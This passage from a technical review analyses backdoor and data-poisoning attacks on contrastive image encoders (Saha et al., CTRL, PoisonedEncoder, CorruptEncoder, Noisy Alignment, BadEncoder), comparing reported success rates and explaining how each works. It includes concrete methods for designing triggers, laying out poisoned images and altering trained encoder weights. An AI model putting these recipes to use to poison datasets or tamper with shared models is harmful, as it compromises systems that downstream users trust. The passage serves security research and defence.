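Results varied widely around these averages, so an attacker with only one attempt at one training run could not count on the average result. Against BYOL, the attack on "gas mask" captured 74% of the available images and the attack on "vacuum cleaner" 6%. Against MSF, the attack on "Rottweiler" failed completely, with 14 false positives compared with 15 for a clean encoder. Which classes were easy targets also depended on the method. The attack on "tabby cat" produced 1,480 false positives against MoCo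 v2, the highest count for that method, but only 35 against MSF. Because each class had its own trigger, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the class from that of the trigger's pattern, or from chance differences between training runs.

### How much poison the attack needs

Saha and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for MoCo v2. At 1%, with the trigger on every image of the target class, the average rose to 1,683 false positives, or 34%. At 0.05%, about 65 images, there were almost no more false positives than with a clean encoder. Their attack with 650 images, a rate of 0.5%, is close in absolute numbers to the backdoor that Carlini and Terzis planted in a CLIP-type model with 300 image-text pairs. That backdoor needed a rate of only 0.01%, but the dataset was over 20 times as large, so comparing the rates overstates how much harder it is to poison images without captions.

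At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, half of all the Rottweiler pictures in the collection carry the trigger. To match that proportion on the open web, an attacker would have to supply as many pictures of Rottweilers as everyone else combined. Saha and colleagues suggest, however, that a few hundred poisoned images might be enough in a much larger collection, even at a low rate.

A test on the full ImageNet, with 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, gives this suggestion little support. The researchers put the trigger on all 1,300 or so Rottweilers, a rate of 0.1%, and trained MoCo v2. The classifier assigned 1,013 triggered images to the target class, up from 52 with a clean encoder, but this is only 2% of the validation images from other classes. In ImageNet-100, the same number of poisoned Rottweilers had caused 43% of such images to be assigned to the target class. Dilution may not be the only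 cause of the drop, since the full ImageNet has many more dog breeds. Four other breeds, including Doberman and Staffordshire bullterrier, were also among the five classes that attracted the most triggered images, so the encoder had partly linked the trigger to dogs in general.

An attacker can exploit this by targeting a broader category. In a second test on the full ImageNet, Saha and colleagues spread the same amount of poison over ten kinds of cat. Afterward, five of the ten classes with the most false positives were kinds of cat.

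The attack is weak without a target class. Saha and colleagues pasted the trigger onto a random 5% of all ImageNet-100 images, ten times as many as in the main experiment, to see whether it would make the classifier less accurate. Accuracy on triggered images was 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for a clean encoder, and one of the five triggers they tried caused most of the drop. They believe the harm was small because the trigger appeared on so many classes that the model did not associate it strongly with any of them.

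### The higher counts in the 2021 preprint

The first version of the paper reports a much stronger attack. Saha and colleagues give an average of 2,383 false positives for MoCo v2 and 2,463 for BYOL over five class-trigger pairs. The BYOL average is too low because it reflects only three of the five results in their table. The correct average is 3,292, or two thirds of the available images.

Two choices in the 2022 preprint account for most of the difference between its figures and the later, lower ones. The preprint poisoned every image of the target class and trained the classifier on all the labels. It also changed these choices one at a time for MoCo v2. Poisoning half the class cut the average from 2,383 to 571, and using 1% of the labels cut it to 1,058. The preprint acknowledges that poisoning an entire class is not feasible in practice, so the later figures are the better guide to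 what an outsider could do.

### Two older tasks that resisted

Jigsaw cuts an image into tiles, shuffles them and trains the network to work out their order. RotNet rotates an image and trains the network to predict the angle. Saha and colleagues expected both methods to resist the attack because neither trains the network to produce similar representations for two views of an image. As they expected, the attack barely changed the false-positive counts.

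Another possible explanation for the 2022 result is that the Jigsaw and RotNet encoders were too poor to learn the association. Classifiers built on them were only about 20% accurate, compared with 50% to 60% for the other three methods. The preprint helps to rule this out. With all the labels available, its Jigsaw and RotNet classifiers reached 46% and 48% accuracy, close to MoCo v2 in the 2022 experiment. Even with the whole target class poisoned, false positives across the five pairs averaged 29 for Jigsaw and 35 for RotNet, compared with 40 and 34 for clean encoders.

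The poison did lower RotNet's accuracy on triggered images. With one trigger, accuracy was 13%, compared with 41% for a clean encoder, yet only 18 of those images were classified as the target class. The trigger disrupted the embeddings but did not move them where the attacker wanted. Developers would gain little by returning to either task, because the encoders are so much less accurate. Neither task is a generative objective, so their resistance is weak evidence about methods that predict missing parts of an image.

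### Poisoning for one chosen photograph

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) describes an attack that uses no trigger. The attacker picks a photograph, such as one of a person without a face mask, and wants a downstream classifier to label it "wearing a mask". Each poisoned image joins that photograph to a picture from the target class, side by side or one above the other. During pre-training, one random crop may show mostly the chosen photograph and the other mostly the target-class picture, and training then pulls their embeddings together.

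This design comes from an optimization problem, which is to find the poisoned images that, after the victim has trained on them, make the photograph's embedding as similar as possible to those of the target class. Solving it directly would require the victim's clean data and loss function, which the attacker doesn't have. Joined pictures are an approximate solution that needs only the chosen photograph and some pictures from the target class, 50 in most of the experiments. They work reasonably well. In one test, the average similarity rose from 0.183 with a clean encoder to 0.689 with a poisoned one.

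Liu and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR10 or of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images, and trained SimCLR on the result. They ran each attack ten times, with a new photograph and target class each time. With CIFAR10, the attack succeeded eight times on STL10 (ten classes of everyday objects and animals), nine times on a face-mask task and five times on EuroSAT (satellite images). With Tiny-ImageNet, it succeeded seven, ten and four times on the same three tasks. The face-mask task may have been the easiest because it has only two classes. With the full ImageNet, the attack on the face-mask task succeeded seven times out of ten. At 1%, however, that attack would use about 13,000 poisoned images to target a single photograph, whereas three image-caption pairs were sometimes enough against a CLIP-type model.

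The attack's success depends on how accurately the downstream classifier labels the target class. On STL10, the attack succeeded in all nine trials for most target classes, but in only one of nine when the target was "dog". The classifier labeled only 49.5% of real dogs correctly, so an embedding close to theirs did not guarantee the label "dog".

Liu and colleagues turned the same idea into a backdoor. They pasted a trigger onto unrelated pictures and joined each one to a picture of an airplane. When 1% of CIFAR10 was poisoned, the STL10 classifier labeled 96.54% of triggered test images as airplanes. This is far above the rates Saha and colleagues obtained, but the images were much smaller and the trigger covered about a tenth of each one. The attacker also needed to know the downstream task to choose suitable pictures.

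### Training the trigger against a simulated victim

If the trigger is a fixed colored square, random crops during the victim's training can cut it off and blurring can smear it. Contrastive training also pushes different images apart, which can separate the poisoned images from the rest of the target class. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore train their trigger to withstand this process.

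Their attacker has a second neural network, a generator g, which takes any image and adds a faint pattern to it. The pattern changes no pixel value by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and it differs from image to image. The attacker also trains a stand-in for the victim's encoder, f. The problem has two levels:

$$\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{sim}\big(f_{\theta}(t_1(g_{\psi}(x))),\, f_{\theta}(t_2(x_r))\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta'}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_b}\left[L_{\mathrm{CL}}(x;\theta')\right]$$

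Here ψ and θ are the weights of the generator and the encoder, t₁ and t₂ are random alterations such as crops, and x_r is a picture from the target class. The inner problem, on the right, trains the stand-in with the contrastive loss L_CL on D_b, the clean data plus target-class pictures carrying the current trigger. The outer problem, on the left, adjusts the generator so that any image x with the trigger gets an embedding close to that of the target class. The attacker alternates between the two problems, taking a few steps on each. Without the inner problem, the attack's success rate against SimSiam, a simplified relative of BYOL, dropped from 84.63% to 17.44%.

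At a poisoning rate of 1%, Sun and colleagues report success rates of 96.45% for SimCLR, 99.82% for BYOL and 98.58% for SimSiam on ImageNet-100. The rates on CIFAR10 were between 85% and 95%. The attacker does not need to know which contrastive method or network the victim uses. A trigger trained with SimSiam and a ResNet-34 still succeeded 82.66% of the time when the victim used a vision transformer.

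Two other assumptions favor the attacker. On ImageNet-100, a rate of 1% again means poisoning every image of the target class, "nautilus". In the default set-up, the attacker trains the stand-in on the victim's own dataset. Sun and colleagues relaxed the second assumption by preparing the trigger on CIFAR10 and mixing other images into the victim's data, and the attack's success rate stayed above 90%.

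One of the paper's results suggests that the attack is less reliable than these figures imply. With the temperature τ in SimCLR's loss set to 0.8, the attack succeeded 81.92% of the time on CIFAR10, but at 0.1 and 0.2 it did no better than chance, about 10% to 12%. Clean accuracy was about 90% in every case, so a victim could defeat the attack by accident, without losing accuracy, by choosing a lower temperature. These success rates are hard to reconcile with the 91.27% that the paper reports for the same method and dataset in its main experiment.

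### Re-tests since 2024

Several groups have now run the earlier attacks alongside their own. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, introduced an attack much like the backdoor version of *PoisonedEncoder*. It places an unrelated picture carrying the trigger next to a picture of the target class. Their main addition is a calculation of the layout most likely to give one crop of each: two pictures of equal size, touching, with the trigger in the middle of the unrelated one. They poisoned about 650 images, as Saha and colleagues did. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, tested six attacks on bare images in a single set-up. These are the success rates on ImageNet-100, with ranges covering the different contrastive methods:

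| Attack | Original paper | Re-tests by other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Colored square | 9% to 29% | 6% to 14% (2024), 34% to 70% (2025), near chance (2026) |
| Trained trigger | 96% to 99.8% | 32% to 78% (2025), about 80% (2026) |
| Noisy Alignment | 65% to 97% | 85% to nearly 100% (2026) |

The results for the colored square range from complete failure to 70% success. Differences in target class could explain much of this range, since the original results varied widely by class, and so could details of the downstream classifier. A single success rate for this attack therefore means little without the class, the trigger and the training recipe.

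Chen, Gui and colleagues found that the trained trigger worked 80% to 90% of the time even on encoders nobody had poisoned. Once they corrected for this, the success rate on CIFAR10 dropped from about 99% to between 9% and 18%. On ImageNet-100 it dropped to between 23% and 47%. Sun and colleagues had reported that the trigger did no better than chance on clean encoders, so the two papers conflict. If the newer result is right, the trigger mostly acts as an adversarial example, a small change to an input that fools even an untampered model. The attack would still produce the wrong label, but removing the poisoned images from the training data would do little to prevent it.

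Dai and colleagues also found that *PoisonedEncoder* never beat chance as a backdoor on CIFAR10. They argue that it works only if the target class is missing from the pre-training data, since otherwise the many clean images of that class interfere. This cannot be the full explanation, because the original backdoor experiment reached 96.54% with airplanes as the target, and CIFAR10 contains thousands of airplanes. CorruptEncoder, a related attack, failed in the same test, while Noisy Alignment exceeded 88% with every method.

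Even with the weaker triggers, poisoned encoders gave triggered images unusually similar embeddings, whatever the images showed. Dai and colleagues propose using this similarity as a watermark. A dataset's owner would plant a trigger in it before release, then query a suspect model to find out whether its developer had trained on the data.

Other recent work extends the attacks to new kinds of systems. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) studies models that sort images into groups without labels. Earlier poisoning studies had largely ignored these models and focused on general-purpose encoders and downstream classifiers. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FIDA*, use triggers for face images, such as a change of makeup or eyebrow shape, that are harder to spot than a colored square. Their attacker modifies a finished encoder but does not poison its pre-training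 data. The face-mask experiments of Liu and colleagues come closer to showing what poisoned images could do to a system that analyzes faces, but they test only a choice between two labels, not the recognition of individual people.

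## Why does matching two views of an image teach a model the trigger?

When a model is pre-trained on images alone, no label links a trigger, such as a colored square, to "Rottweiler". Each training step only makes the embeddings of two crops of one picture more alike. Researchers agree that this can plant a backdoor but disagree about how. If the backdoor forms when one crop contains the trigger and the other contains the dog, a developer could prevent it by changing how the training software crops pictures, but that change might do little good if the backdoor forms when both crops contain the trigger and the dog.

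### The trigger in one crop and the dog in the other

In the 2021 version of their paper, Saha and colleagues proposed that cropping creates the link between the trigger and the target class. Suppose an attacker pastes the square onto a photograph of a Rottweiler. The training software takes two random crops, and sometimes only one of them contains the square. Training then pulls the embedding of that crop toward the embedding of the one that shows only the dog. After many such pairs, the square alone produces dog-like features, and a downstream classifier labels a goose with a square on it as a Rottweiler.

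An experiment in the 2022 version tested this idea by controlling where the trigger could appear. MoCo v2 processes the two views in separate branches, and normally both views come from the poisoned picture. In the control, one branch, picked at random, received a crop of the poisoned picture and the other received a crop of the clean original, so the trigger could never appear in both views. Pairs with the trigger in exactly one view were still common. For instance, if a crop keeps the trigger half the time, they make up half of the pairs from poisoned pictures in both ordinary training and the control. If these pairs caused the backdoor, the model trained in the control should still have had it.

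Instead it almost disappeared. These are the average false-positive counts, out of a possible 4,950:

| Training data | False positives |
|---|---|
| Clean | 22.8 |
| Poisoned, trigger can appear in both views | 461.1 |
| Poisoned, trigger in one view only | 52.0 |
| The same, plus the trigger on random pictures in both views | 46.8 |

The last row addresses the objection that a model may not learn to recognize a trigger that never appears in both views. Saha and colleagues therefore also pasted the trigger onto random pictures, equal to another 0.5% of the dataset, and let it appear in both views of those pictures. This gave the model practice in recognizing the trigger without tying it to one class, and the attack still failed. The extra pictures showed the trigger with many other classes, which could have weakened its link to the target class, but the third row doesn't have that problem.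 They concluded that their attack probably does not depend on the trigger being in one view only.

### A rigid pattern that only one class carries

Their replacement explanation starts with the fact that the trigger varies little. Rottweilers differ in pose, lighting and background, while the square always has the same colors and layout, so a network can easily learn to detect it. The square is also rare, appearing in only about five of every thousand other pictures at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, so it helps the network tell which two views belong together. Because the attacker pastes the square only onto Rottweilers, it always appears with Rottweiler features, and the network learns to associate the two.

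This fits with the attack being weak when Saha and colleagues spread the trigger over random classes. It also fits a CIFAR-10 result from Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*. They pasted a 5 × 5 pixel patch onto pictures of the target class, either at a random position or always in the lower right corner. With random positions, the attack succeeded between 33% and 53% of the time, depending on the contrastive method. With the patch in the corner, it succeeded about 11% of the time, which is chance.

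Li and colleagues attribute the failure of the attack with a fixed corner patch to random crops, which usually cut off the corner. If a crop keeps the corner one time in ten, 18% of pairs have the patch in exactly one view, but only 1% have it in both. Fixing the patch in the corner therefore removes nearly all the pairs that share the trigger but leaves a fair number in which one view has it. The attack's failure suggests that the shared pairs matter more. This is weaker evidence than the one-view control, because the patch also appears less often overall during training.

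### CTRL, a trigger in every crop

Li and colleagues designed an attack, CTRL, in which the trigger almost always appears in both views. CTRL slightly strengthens a few chosen frequencies in a picture's color channels. This adds a faint pattern that repeats across the whole picture, so every crop contains some of it. The separate-crops explanation requires crops without the trigger, so it cannot account for this backdoor.

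With 1% of the data poisoned, CTRL did better than the randomly placed patch on all three datasets. The ranges cover SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam:

| Dataset | Patch at a random position | CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33% to 53% | 62% to 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4% to 6% | 42% to 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 6% to 10% | 20% to 39% |

To explain why this works, they assume that the embedding of a poisoned picture is a mixture. If o stands for the features of the target-class object, t for those of the trigger and m for the embedding of the picture that contains both, then

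$$m = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,t$$

where α, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the embedding. Training raises the similarity between m and m′, the embedding of a second view of the same picture. Multiplying out gives

$$m \cdot m' = (1-\alpha)^2\, o \cdot o' + \alpha^2\, t \cdot t' + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,(o \cdot t' + t \cdot o')$$

The first term matches the object with itself, the second matches the trigger with itself, and the last matches the object in one view with the trigger in the other. Training can raise the total by making trigger features resemble object features, even though each view contains both. If α is 0.5, the last term has half the total weight. If α is 0.1, it has 18%, and the first term has 81%.

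From this, Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on how similar a triggered picture from another class becomes to the target class. One way to derive it is to suppose that training has brought the two views of a poisoned picture to a similarity of at least 1 − ε. Let c be the similarity between trigger features and target-class features. No similarity can exceed 1, so the equation above gives

$$1-\varepsilon \le (1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)c, \quad\text{hence}\quad c \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

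A triggered picture of a goose contains the trigger features with weight α. Its goose features have, on average, no similarity to the target class. Its expected similarity to a target-class picture is therefore αc, which is at least

$$\alpha - \frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

With ε at 0.1, this bound is 0.04 for a weak trigger (α = 0.1), peaks at about 0.55 when α is near 0.78, and is below zero at 0.95. Li and colleagues take this to show that a trigger can be too strong as well as too weak, but a falling lower bound does not prove that the similarity falls. The derivation also relies on the mixture assumption, which holds only approximately and would fail for a network that ignored the object whenever it detected the trigger.

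Their measurements support the conclusion better than the proof does. They took 1,000 triggered pictures and found the 100 nearest neighbors of each among clean CIFAR-10 images. As they strengthened the trigger, the share of neighbors from the target class rose from zero to 100% and then dropped back to zero. The attack success rate also rose and fell, but at slightly higher trigger strengths.

The embeddings of triggered pictures also seem to move toward the kind of object in the target class rather than a particular label. When the downstream dataset lacked the target class "truck", the classifier tended to label triggered pictures as buses, pickup trucks or trains. Saha and colleagues had found something similar with dog breeds.

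### Does invariance help the attacker?

Earlier research had found that self-supervised learning can make models more robust to adversarial examples. A likely reason is that the network learns invariance, giving a picture and its altered copies nearly the same embedding, so small changes have less effect. Based on CTRL, Li and colleagues argue that the same training ties the trigger to the object, so the property that protects against adversarial examples may also make backdoors easy to plant.

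They present this as speculation, and none of the experiments described above varies a network's invariance to see whether robustness rises while resistance to backdoors falls. Their claim that self-supervised and supervised models are comparably vulnerable also rests partly on a setting that favors the attacker. The 99% success rate on CIFAR-10 requires a trigger five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned images. When the trigger was equally strong in both, the rate in that experiment was 36%.

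Later tests show that invariance can also work against the attacker. Training a network to ignore blurring also trains it to ignore a faint pattern that blurring wipes out. In the Noisy Alignment paper, Chen and colleagues ran CTRL on CIFAR-10 and got success rates of only 11% to 22%. When they removed blurring from the random alterations, the rates rose to between 40% and 81%. Li and colleagues do not list blurring among the alterations in their own experiments, which probably explains much of the difference between the two papers' results. On ImageNet-100, Chen and colleagues never got CTRL's success rate above 5%.

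Blurring may be only part of the explanation. Dai and colleagues found that CTRL succeeded 97.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, about 66% with BYOL and no more often than chance with MoCo v2. Invariance therefore makes a backdoor possible only for triggers that survive the alterations the victim uses.

### Learning the object and the trigger together

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, largely the same group (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) later compared backdoors in contrastive and supervised learning, poisoning 1% of the training images in each case. In most of their attacks the poisoned images all came from the target class, so even the supervised networks received correct labels.

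The supervised networks learned the trigger early and separately. With some triggers, the loss on poisoned images dropped to almost zero within the first few passes over the data, long before the loss on clean images did. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at about the same pace. A filter that flagged 1% of the images based on their loss caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in supervised training but only 2.4% in contrastive training.

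If a network could match poisoned views by the trigger alone, its loss on them should fall sooner than its loss on clean images. The loss on poisoned views was slightly lower on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, but it did not fall noticeably faster. This counts against a simple version of the rigid-pattern explanation, since the trigger apparently does not replace the object as the feature that the network matches.

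The embeddings differed too. Li and colleagues looked at the nearest neighbors of clean pictures from the target class. In a MoCo encoder trained on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbors were poisoned pictures, and the same share were clean pictures of the target class. In the supervised networks, poisoned pictures were no more common among the neighbors than pictures of unrelated classes. A supervised network can keep poisoned pictures far from the target class because its final layer can learn to give two distant regions the same label. A contrastive encoder has no such layer, so the attack works only if the triggered pictures already lie near the target class.

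Triggered pictures form a dense cluster close to the target class. They do not scatter among the clean pictures, although Li and colleagues describe the two kinds as "entangled". On a scale where the tightest pair of classes has an average distance of zero, triggered pictures were at 0.0 from one another and every clean class was at 0.56 or more.

The response to the trigger also developed alongside object recognition across the encoder's layers. A classifier trained on the output of an early layer of a SimCLR encoder was 64.5% accurate, and the attack succeeded 15.2% of the time. With the full encoder, accuracy was 83.1% and the attack succeeded 86.4% of the time.

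The clearest difference appeared when they varied the trigger's strength. In supervised learning, a stronger trigger raised the success rate to about 100%, where it stayed. In contrastive learning, success rose and then collapsed. These are the results for square patches on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide:

| Patch width in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
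| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

An attack with a very small patch does no better than chance. With a very large one, the network can match the two views by the patch and ignore the object, so the poisoned pictures lose their connection to the target class. The success rate then falls close to zero, even though a tenth of the test pictures belong to the target class, because with a large patch on them even these no longer receive their own label.

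A patch 20 pixels wide covers 39% of the picture, so it may hide the object. But Li and colleagues found the same rise and fall with CTRL's faint pattern, which hides nothing. They also estimated how much information a poisoned picture's embedding retained about the clean original. In supervised learning, this information fell quickly to a minimum while the attack kept working, but in contrastive learning the attack worked best while some of it remained.

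These findings describe a difference in mechanism but do not settle whether supervised or contrastive learning is more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues trained supervised classifiers on Saha and colleagues' poisoned images. The attack succeeded 24.8% of the time on ImageNet-100, less often than with any of the four contrastive methods they tested, but 80.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, more often than with any of the four.

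### CorruptEncoder and the return of separate crops

The experiments so far suggest that the backdoor forms when both views contain the trigger and the object. In *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, however, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) returned to separate crops, with the trigger in one view and the object in the other, and built a stronger attack. They argue that pasting a trigger onto a picture of the target class works poorly because both views then come from the same target-class picture, so training does little to link the trigger to the object. Their attack, CorruptEncoder, puts the trigger and an object of the target class in different parts of an unrelated background picture.

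They calculated how often random cropping separates the two. Let s be the width of a square crop and S the smaller side of the picture. The probability that a crop of width s lies inside the object and does not touch the trigger is p₁(s). The probability that a crop of that width contains the whole trigger and none of the object is p₂(s). The software draws the two crops independently, so the chance of getting both is the product. Averaging over all crop sizes gives

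$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_{0}^{S} p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

If at some crop size the first probability is 30% and the second is 20%, that size contributes 6% to the average. Crops smaller than the trigger contribute nothing because they cannot contain it, and crops larger than the object also contribute nothing. The formula counts only pairs with the object in the first crop. Also counting the reverse order would double p but not change which pictures have the highest p.

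The calculation simplifies real training by treating every crop width from zero to S as equally likely. In the MoCo v2 settings that Chen and colleagues list, however, every crop covers at least a fifth of the picture's area. So p is better for ranking poisoned pictures than for estimating how often the crops separate.

If separate crops drive the attack, its success rate should rise and fall with p. Zhang and colleagues varied the proportions of the poisoned images and found that the success rate peaked when p did. Placing the trigger where it maximizes p also worked better than placing it at random.

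The attack should also fail without cropping, and it did. Its success rate dropped from 89.9% to 2%, about the same as for a clean encoder trained without cropping. With cropping as the only alteration, it was 69.3%. Training without cropping also halved the encoder's accuracy, from 61% to 31%, which might explain the drop in success. But forcing the two crops to lie close together cut success to 0.9% while lowering accuracy by only five points. This is strong evidence that the attack relies on separate crops, at least for CorruptEncoder.

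Zhang and colleagues compared four attacks by poisoning 650 images, or 0.5% of ImageNet-100, and training MoCo v2. They tested the encoder on the same 100 classes, on 100 other ImageNet classes, and on collections of pet and flower photographs. Each figure is the average of three trials:

| Downstream task | Saha and colleagues | CTRL | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 5.5% | 28.8% | 76.7% | 96.2% |
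| 100 other classes | 14.3% | 20.5% | 53.2% | 89.9% |
| Pets | 4.6% | 35.4% | 45.8% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | 1% | 18% | 44.4% | 89% |

The two attacks in the right-hand columns both put the trigger and the object in different parts of the picture. They needed three pictures of the target class, while the other attacks needed 650 each. But PoisonedEncoder was less reliable than CorruptEncoder, succeeding 7.3% of the time against 90.6% with Rottweiler as the target among the 100 other classes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that PoisonedEncoder links the trigger partly to the backgrounds of the few pictures it reuses.

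### Do the two findings conflict?

Saha and colleagues found that a trigger in only one view hardly works, while Zhang and colleagues found that it works very well. The other content of the views could explain this difference, but that is an inference from the published experiments, and neither group tested it directly.

In the one-view control, both views came from the same photograph of a Rottweiler, and only one had the square. The network could match them by the dog, so the square was another random alteration, like a change of color. Contrastive training teaches a network to ignore such alterations, so the control may have trained it to disregard the trigger. In the crops that CorruptEncoder aims for, one view has the object without the trigger, and the other has the trigger without the object. The network has little to match except the trigger with the object, so training has to link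 them.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to a direct test. They controlled the training process and fed the network pairs in which one view was a picture of the target class and the other was an unrelated picture with the trigger on it. As in the one-view control, no pair had the trigger in both views, but here the views had no object in common either. The attack succeeded between 96.1% and 98.5% of the time on ImageNet-100, depending on the method, whereas only about 1% of triggered images ended up in the target class in the one-view control. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the length of training, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

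In an appendix, Chen and colleagues give a related argument in terms of information. They argue that the best pair of views shares only the link between trigger and target. If each view contains parts of both, the network can use the extra shared content as a shortcut and neglect that link.

The effect of trigger size also supports this explanation. When both views contain the trigger and the object, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues, the network can match a large patch with itself and ignore the object, so the attack fails. When the trigger and the object are in separate views, the network cannot match the patch with itself, so a larger patch should not weaken the attack. Chen and colleagues tested larger triggers in an attack that separates the two, and its success rate rose from 53.4% with a patch 30 pixels wide to 84.8% at 50 pixels and 99.0% at 150. A 150-pixel patch covers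 about 45% of a standard 224 × 224 image, a larger share than the patches that made the other attack almost completely ineffective.

If this inference is right, contrastive training can teach a model the trigger in two ways. When both views contain the trigger and the object, the model learns a weak association between trigger and object, and only if neither dominates. It learns a much stronger association when one view contains the trigger and the other contains the object. Ordinary random crops of a Rottweiler with a square on it mostly produce the first kind of pair, which would explain why the original attack worked on so few images.

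### Suppressing the rest of the picture

Chen and colleagues think a strong attack has to link the trigger to the target object and also make the encoder stop responding to the object already in the image. In their example, a picture of a panda contains a trigger that should make a classifier label it a dog. The classifier might give "dog" 32% and "panda" 54%, so the trigger has had an effect, but "panda" still scores higher.

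They express this by splitting the embedding v of a triggered picture into two parts. One part, of length a, points in the direction u of the target class. The other, v⊥, is at right angles to it and contains everything else, such as the panda. The cosine similarity to the target class is then

$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}$$

If a is 0.6 and the remainder has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Shrinking the remainder to 0.2 raises the similarity to 0.95 without changing a. Chen and colleagues call increasing a "alignment" and shrinking the remainder "noise compression", and they argue that earlier poisoning attacks achieve only alignment.

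The algebra does not establish this. Contrastive methods usually compare embeddings of length 1, for which a² and the square of the remainder add up to 1. Increasing one therefore reduces the other, so alignment and compression describe the same change. In practice, the attacks differ in which pictures carry the trigger. Saha and colleagues put it only on pictures of the target class, so their network never had to ignore an object from another class, such as a panda. Noisy Alignment puts it on pictures of other things, and cropping then pairs those with pictures of the target class, so the network learns to ignore whatever else is in a picture that contains the trigger.

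Noisy Alignment depends on cropping as much as CorruptEncoder does. When Chen and colleagues required every crop to cover at least 80% of the picture, so that no crop could isolate one half, its success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5%. These are their results on ImageNet-100 with 650 poisoned images. "CorruptEncoder+" is an improved version of the attack, and "Ready-made pairs" is the experiment in which they controlled the training:

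| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored square | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
| Ready-made pairs | 97.3% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 97.7% |

Noisy Alignment did best of the three poisoning attacks with every method, although with BYOL it beat the colored square by only 1.2 points. The CorruptEncoder+ results are hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison, in which CorruptEncoder scored 96.2% and the colored square 5.5%. Here, CorruptEncoder+ and the square scored nearly the same with MoCo v2, and the square scored far higher with BYOL and SimSiam, so separating the trigger from the object does not guarantee a stronger attack.

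The length of training may explain part of the discrepancy. Chen and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder's success rate reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes over the data and then often declined. They report the rate at the end of training. They conjecture that late in training, the pressure to spread embeddings apart weakens the link between trigger and object. This can't be the full explanation, since the decline also occurred with BYOL, whose loss has no term that pushes embeddings apart.

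CorruptEncoder's failure in the CIFAR-10 tests by Dai and colleagues is also hard to explain. They attribute it to the clean images of the target class in the pre-training data, but Zhang and colleagues got their 96.2% with such images present. CIFAR-10's small image size might matter more, though nobody has tested this.

Noisy Alignment's lead over CorruptEncoder+ is also weak evidence for noise compression, because both attacks put the trigger on unrelated pictures and they differ in how many pictures of the target class they use. Chen and colleagues gave their own attack about 650, as many as there were poisoned images, while CorruptEncoder+ used its official set of reference pictures, which in the original experiments numbered fewer than ten per class. On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment kept improving until it had about 1,000 of these pictures. Some of its advantage may therefore come from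 showing the network more varied examples of the target class.

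## What happens if the attacker alters an encoder that has already been trained?

An attacker who has a trained encoder can link the trigger to the target class directly by changing the encoder's weights, rather than relying on someone else's training run to learn the link from poisoned data. *BadEncoder* (Jia et al.) does this, and in its main experiments the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on every task. Accuracy on clean images usually stayed within one percentage point of the original.

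Users build on the encoder without knowing it has been altered. It may come from a dishonest provider or from someone who has altered and republished an honest provider's model. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* that a republisher can use a deceptive web address to trick people into downloading the altered copy.

### How BadEncoder changes the weights

The attacker needs the clean encoder f, a pool D of unlabeled pictures, a trigger e and one or more reference images of the target class, which a web search can supply. They choose a downstream task to attack but never see the user's data. Starting from a copy of f, they train an altered encoder f′ to lower three losses. For reference images x₁ to x_r, these are

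$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|\,r}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{j=1}^{r} s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(x_j)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} s\big(f'(x_j),\, f(x_j)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

where s is cosine similarity and x ⊕ e is the picture x with the trigger pasted on. Lowering L₀ pulls triggered pictures toward the reference images. Lowering L₁ keeps the reference images where the clean encoder put them. Jia and colleagues call the weighted sum of these two the effectiveness loss. L₂, the utility loss, keeps the embeddings of ordinary pictures close to their original values. The attacker minimizes L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, with both weights set to 1 in most of the experiments.

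Before the tampering, f′ and f are identical, so L₁ and L₂ are both −1, the lowest possible value. If triggered pictures have an average similarity of 0.2 to the reference image, L₀ is −0.2 and the total is −2.2. If training then raises this similarity to 0.95 and lowers the other two to 0.99 and 0.98, the total falls to −2.92, close to the minimum of −3.

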